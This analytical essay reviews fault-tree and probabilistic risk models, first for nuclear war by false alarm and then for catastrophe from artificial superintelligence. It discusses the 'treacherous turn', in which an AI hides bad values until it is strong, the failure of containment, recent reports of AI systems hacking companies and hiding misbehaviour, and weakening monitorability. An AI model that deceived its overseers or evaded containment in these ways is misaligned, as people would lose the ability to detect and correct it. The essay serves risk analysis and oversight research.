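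Barrett and colleagues also check their result against Hellman's estimate that deterrence fails at a rate "on the order of one percent per year". This is close to their base-case median, but Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from all causes. If both figures were right, false alarms would account for nearly all of the risk, which is hard to believe. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from Hellman.

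Hellman's narrower estimate, for wars that begin with a crisis like the one over Cuba, is a better comparison for Safe Calm. It is the product of four numbers: 0.06 initiating events a year, a one-third chance that one becomes a crisis, a 10–50% chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10–50% chance that this escalates to full-scale war. The result is 0.0002 to 0.005 a year. The 2013 model has no equivalent of the last step, and without that step Hellman's range becomes 0.002 to 0.01. The Safe Calm median of 0.003 is inside this range, and the mean of 0.01 is at the top. The agreement is only rough, because Hellman's range includes every way that a crisis could turn nuclear, and Safe Calm includes only false alarms.

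Baum's review also covers a 2013 estimate by Carl Lundgren, who put the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War at 61%. Over four decades, that is about 2% a year, the same as the base-case mean. But Lundgren included crises and conventional wars as well as false alarms, and many of his inputs were personal estimates.

### Fault trees and the alternatives

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, compare methods for estimating the probability of existential catastrophe. They rate fault trees "medium" for rigour, usefulness and accessibility to small research groups, but "low" for handling uncertainty. They like that a fault tree shows where a safeguard would help, but warn that one that is not faithful or detailed enough may mislead decision-makers and give them false confidence. The submarine estimate could mislead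 in this way because the tree does not include whether officers trust the other side during a crisis.

The low rating for uncertainty seems a little harsh on the 2013 model, which gives a range for most inputs and reports the full spread of results. But the model cannot represent links between its parts, such as a crisis that makes false alarms more frequent. For this, Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of one event can depend on whether others have occurred. Any fault tree has an equivalent Bayesian network, so one could convert Barrett and colleagues' tree and add the missing links. However, each link would need its own probabilities, and little public data is available to estimate them. Beard and colleagues acknowledge that when evidence is sparse, a Bayesian network's results can depend heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions.

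Baum concedes that the existing estimates are "easy to poke holes in", but thinks the main obstacle is that policymakers rarely ask for risk analysis. He therefore recommends that analysts concentrate on outreach to decision-makers for now. He may be right about the lack of demand, but the 2013 model would only partly answer an official who asked whether a lower alert level would make nuclear war less likely.

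### The models of 2016 and 2018

In the 2016 RAND report, Barrett drew fault trees for two further routes to inadvertent war, without estimating probabilities. One begins with a conventional war near Russia that draws in American forces. The United States then crosses Russia's threshold for using nuclear weapons, either because its leaders misjudge that threshold or because its forces make a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target. Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon, and a strategic launch follows. Barrett points out that standard Western doctrine calls for early strikes on air defences and command posts, which Russian leaders might see as a threat to the state's existence.

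In the other route, Dead Hand leads to a launch only if it is switched on, its sensors detect an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow, communications with the leadership fail at about the same time, and an operator in a bunker lets the launch proceed. Terrorists could cause the explosion, or a meteor could imitate one. About eight meteors a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, but one is extremely unlikely to do so near Moscow while the other conditions are met. Dead Hand could also make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trust it to retaliate have less reason to act on an uncertain warning.

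Barrett also proposed ways to make up for weaknesses in Russia's warning system, which in late 2015 had only one working satellite after a period with none. The United States could keep its submarines in areas that Russian satellites cover, reopen talks on a joint warning centre, or let Russia place sensors near American missile silos. These steps would help Russian officers recognise a false alarm, whereas moving submarines further away only gives them more time. Other steps that might reassure Russia, such as using less accurate warheads, could conflict with the American policy of being able to attack enemy nuclear forces. Barrett added that if the United States seemed more worried about nuclear risks, other countries might be more tempted to threaten it with nuclear weapons.

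Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville designed their 2018 model to cover every important route to nuclear war between any states. In six of its 14 scenarios, a country knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first after a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis escalates, either intentionally or inadvertently. In the other eight, a country wrongly believes that it is under attack. Four of these start with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack, and four start with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a non-military event, human error or a technical fault.

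Separating the causes of false alarms helps because different causes have different remedies. For example, better equipment reduces technical faults, and governments can avoid provocative exercises when tensions are high. The 2018 model also improves on the assumption that false alarms are equally common in calm periods and crises, since countries often hold more military exercises when tensions are high.

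Baum, de Neufville and Barrett compiled 60 historical incidents as a first step towards calculating probabilities, but gave no estimates because these would require "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite mistaken. Experts disagree on how close the incidents came to nuclear war. Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House think many came quite close, while Bruno Tertrais argues that none has come close since 1945. In 2013 Barrett and Baum had quantified one route to war, for which they had counts of false alarms, but they had only one case to inform the final step, the decision to launch.

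## The method applied to catastrophic AI risk

Barrett and Baum (2017) applied the fault tree to catastrophe from artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They had no counts of past events to use. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* presents their model, ASI-PATH, which maps how an ASI could take control from humanity and cause a global catastrophe.

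They cite the 2013 nuclear model as one of several precedents, along with fault trees for nuclear power plants and homeland security. Their companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), draws on the nuclear model more directly, referring readers to the 2013 article for the mathematics of combining rates and probabilities.

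### Six conditions and an uncertain structure

The top event in ASI-PATH is a major global catastrophe that an ASI causes. It begins with a "seed AI", which improves its own hardware or software, or builds better successors, until the result is superintelligent. This process is the "takeoff". The ASI then gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

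- Superintelligence from an AI takeoff is possible.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

An AND gate joins the conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Lower layers add detail, such as whether the seed AI is a general AI at about human level, a specialist in AI research, or an emulation of a human brain.

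The containment layer is ambiguous. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting ASI fails, but they then restate this as the AI taking off *and* nobody containing the result. If each safeguard had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment would fail 75% of the time under OR but only 25% under AND. AND fits their definition of containment better, because either safeguard would be enough to keep the AI from gaining its advantage.

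Barrett and Baum also add "decision nodes", which represent choices that could lower the risk. Arrows connect each choice to the events it might influence. Review boards could stop dangerous projects, and funding for safety research could improve attempts to give an AI safe goals. Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI's hardware or software, could prevent an escape. The decision nodes show such measures in the diagram itself, whereas in 2013 Barrett and colleagues had tested measures by changing the model's inputs and running it again.

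A more unusual addition is a gate labelled "AND/OR?", which Barrett and Baum use where they don't know whether AND or OR is correct. One of these gates covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else. If any one measure would be enough, the attempt fails only when all four fail (AND), but if developers need all four, a single failure is enough (OR). If each measure had an independent 50% chance of failing, the attempt would fail 6% of the time under AND and 94% under OR. Better estimates for the individual measures would not show which gate is correct. The nuclear model has a milder version of this problem, which Barrett and colleagues handled by running Danger Calm and Safe Calm separately.

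Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to ASI-PATH. Many of the values were highly uncertain, and they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research. In the companion chapter, they say large parts of any such tree would have no empirical data. Analysts would therefore have to rely on expert judgment, which they say has a poor record in forecasting AI. They suggest asking AI experts which steps matter and forecasting experts how long such steps usually take.

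### The first numbers

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy made a first attempt at quantification in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017). They set the probability of three conditions to 1: that superintelligence is possible, that someone creates a seed AI that takes off, and that nothing deters the ASI. For the other three, they used a published disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

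On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad values behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thinks such an AI would find the deception too hard to maintain and would reveal its values before it learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

Bostrom also thinks that giving an AI human values is very difficult, while Goertzel considers it harder than teaching most concepts but manageable. Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because it would be less likely to achieve them if it changed them. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds might converge on universal values, although humans could find some versions of these abhorrent.

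| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to make goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| **Product** | **0.51** | **0.10** | | **0.25** |

Baum and colleagues inferred the probabilities from the two men's positions; neither man gave these figures. The weights are the researchers' judgment of which man is more likely to be right.

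The model assumes that a seed AI exists and takes off, so its result of 0.25 is the probability of catastrophe under those conditions, not the probability of catastrophe in any given period. Baum and colleagues say it probably overestimates the overall risk, since people may never create a seed AI. They made the estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration, and some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The values would also differ from one AI to another. Bostrom and Goertzel could both be mistaken, in which case the probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

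Equal weights give nearly the same result, 0.26, but mostly by luck. Baum and colleagues favour Goertzel on two conditions and Bostrom on the third, and the differences cancel. Their method also treats the three disagreements as unrelated. If either Goertzel or Bostrom were right on all three conditions, with equal odds for each man, the average would be 0.31. In the companion chapter, Barrett and Baum warned that combining experts who start from different basic assumptions can hide what they disagree about.

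The confinement example is more useful than the total. Strong confinement makes an escape less likely, but it might also cut the AI off from the people and data it needs to learn human values. With the weighted values, lowering the chance of containment failure from 0.51 to 0.40 would leave the risk about the same if the chance of unsafe goals rose from 0.55 to 0.70. Bostrom favours strict isolation, and Goertzel favours an open project. The model doesn't settle which is safer, but it shows that each would need to demonstrate how his approach affects both probabilities.

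### Deception in 2017 and 2026

Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1. In 2017 AIs could learn complex tasks such as recognising faces, but were far from able to outwit people through elaborate deception. Baum and colleagues also expected an AI to misbehave openly long before it could deceive anyone, which would leave plenty of time to contain it.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), published by the AI evaluation group METR, describes recent incidents in which AI systems pursued goals their supervisors would not have approved of, such as hacking other companies. The systems left a lot of evidence in their logs and written reasoning, and Rein concludes that current AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour. These incidents look more like a sordid stumble than a treacherous turn. But people mostly learn about the cases that an AI failed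 to hide, so known incidents will tend to favour Goertzel's view even if it is wrong.

The expectation that there will be plenty of time looks weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated. These findings don't show that any system is hiding bad values, but they make hidden bad values harder to rule out.

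A weight of 0.1 now seems too low, but raising it to 0.9 would only increase the total from 0.25 to 0.29, because Baum and colleagues set the two containment values just 0.1 apart. They reasoned that judging an AI's values is only one part of containing it. That small gap seems more questionable than the weight. An AI that can fake good values could also convince its developers that they had made its goals safe, so deception could raise the probability of two conditions at once.

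### How the two trees compare

| | Nuclear model | ASI-PATH |
|---|---|---|
| Top event | Launch on a false alarm | Global catastrophe from an ASI |
| Start of the chain | False alarms, with seven years of US counts | Creation of a seed AI, with no cases to count |
| Middle steps | A fixed sequence of conferences | Takeoff and failed containment, with no set procedure |
| Final step | Leaders decide to launch (one alarm reached them) | The ASI acts on unsafe goals (no cases) |
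| Result | Yearly probability, with a range | No numbers in the original; later a single probability with no time period |
| Check against history | 37 years without a launch | None |

The nuclear model can give a yearly rate because false alarms recur. Barrett and Baum suggest that a model of ASI could similarly use the rate at which groups try to build one, and treat its creation as a Poisson process. A Poisson process assumes that events are independent, which would be hard to defend here because the first ASI to gain a decisive advantage might prevent any others, or there might be nobody left to build them.

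The formula for events that have never happened transfers even less well. In the nuclear model, every alarm that officers dismiss is evidence that they will dismiss the next one. This is reasonable because a faulty sensor doesn't behave strategically. If the treacherous turn is a real possibility, good behaviour by a weak AI is little evidence of how a strong one will behave, since an AI with bad values would also behave well while it was weak. A thousand uneventful tests would lower the formula's mean to about 0.1%, even though they would do little to rule out a treacherous turn.

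The practice of dividing a catastrophe into steps does carry over, and it lets people see where they disagree and where a safeguard would act. The method's weaknesses carry over too. In the companion chapter, Barrett and Baum warn that uniform distributions are sensitive to the structure of the model. If an analyst knew nothing about ASI-PATH's six conditions and gave each a uniform range from 0 to 1, the mean risk would be 1.6%. With only three conditions, it would be 12.5%. The two figures would differ only because of how finely the tree divided the problem.

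### AI risk models in 2025 and 2026

The code of practice for the EU's AI Act now calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but does not define it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe the problems that remain unresolved. It concentrates on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on some forms of loss of control.

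This newer work seems to share roots with the 2013 nuclear model rather than descend from it. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. An event tree works forward from an event to its possible outcomes. Hellman drew on the same engineering tradition to analyze deterrence. Jackson and colleagues cite neither the 2013 model nor ASI-PATH, and the Barrett they cite is Steve Barrett, a different researcher.

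Engineers can usually list the ways a reactor might fail, but they have no such list for a general-purpose AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with the system's characteristics, such as its capabilities and what it has access to. Assessors ask what harm each could lead to, then trace the steps forward from the system and backward from the harm. They record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook and place each risk in a band instead of calculating an exact probability. The method helps assessors search for dangers more systematically, but the bands still depend on their judgment.

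Jackson and colleagues compare two more quantitative proposals. In the scenario-based one, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, analysts multiply the frequency of attempted attacks by their chance of success and the harm they would do. They start with historical data, then ask experts how an AI with given test scores would change each step, and run a Monte Carlo simulation. This proposal is the closest in form to the 2013 model. It suits cyberattacks, which are common enough to count. But any selection of scenarios leaves others out, so the total may be only a lower bound on the risk, and a lower bound is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

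The other proposal, from Jackson and several of the same colleagues, uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set level of risk. The network can represent defences and links between steps, which can greatly change the estimate. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent and 50% of the time if they all succeed or fail together. AI capabilities tend to improve together, yet most current models treat them as independent. Including the links is difficult because a model with ten variables has 45 pairs to consider, with little data for any of them. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

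A preprint from June 2026 estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI, which ASI-PATH and the two proposals do not. It joins a fault tree for the causes to an event tree for the consequences. The model has six threats, each with two or three barriers that might fail, and gives a median probability of 12.8% by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is much narrower than the nuclear model's, whose upper end was 350 times its lower end even though the model drew on years of counted alarms.

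The narrow interval is a poor measure of how much anyone knows, because the simulation draws each input independently and high and low values mostly cancel. The total would be about 4% with every input at the low end of its range and about 30% with every input at the high end. The inputs could easily be wrong in the same direction, because the same barriers appear under several threats and many of the values are loose inferences from a few sources.

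### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology objects to relying on a single probability. He argues that probability handles randomness well, but that uncertainty about an AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side in six definitely has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. "Plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides, but that answer doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

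For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. In one study, sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and worried experts put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against one and how much they think they don't know.

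This depends on how Lohn converts the three parts into a probability, which is by leaving out the ignorance and dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by all the evidence. The worried group's probability of 0.25 is therefore based on only 0.2% of the relevant information. If they instead split their ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, their probability would be 0.5. Lohn's analysis is a useful reminder to ask experts what they mean, but it is weak evidence that the two groups might agree about the case for catastrophe.

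Combining experts' judgments is also difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign their remaining weight to ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, the Belief falls to 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probability. Lohn recommends that policymakers still ask for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

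That would have helped with the 2017 estimate. Baum and colleagues reported 0.25 while saying that the true value could be almost anything, which is close to reporting a low Belief and a high Plausibility. It would also help with parts of the nuclear model. The alarm counts describe something partly random, but the uniform range for a launch in a crisis reflects almost pure ignorance. Lohn's objection applies less to the newer models of cyberattacks, because Lohn accepts that probability often works where analysts have statistics.

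Lohn is also one of Jackson's co-authors, and their paper offers another way to deal with ignorance, though not in reply to Lohn's brief. They recommend building several models on different assumptions and comparing the results. If the models give different estimates of a risk but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, that may be enough for a decision.

In both the Danger Calm and Safe Calm cases of the nuclear model, moving the submarines reduces the median more than lowering the alert level does, so a policymaker could act on that ranking without knowing which case is right. But both cases rely on the same assumption about trust in a crisis, and if that assumption is wrong, the ranking could be wrong in both.
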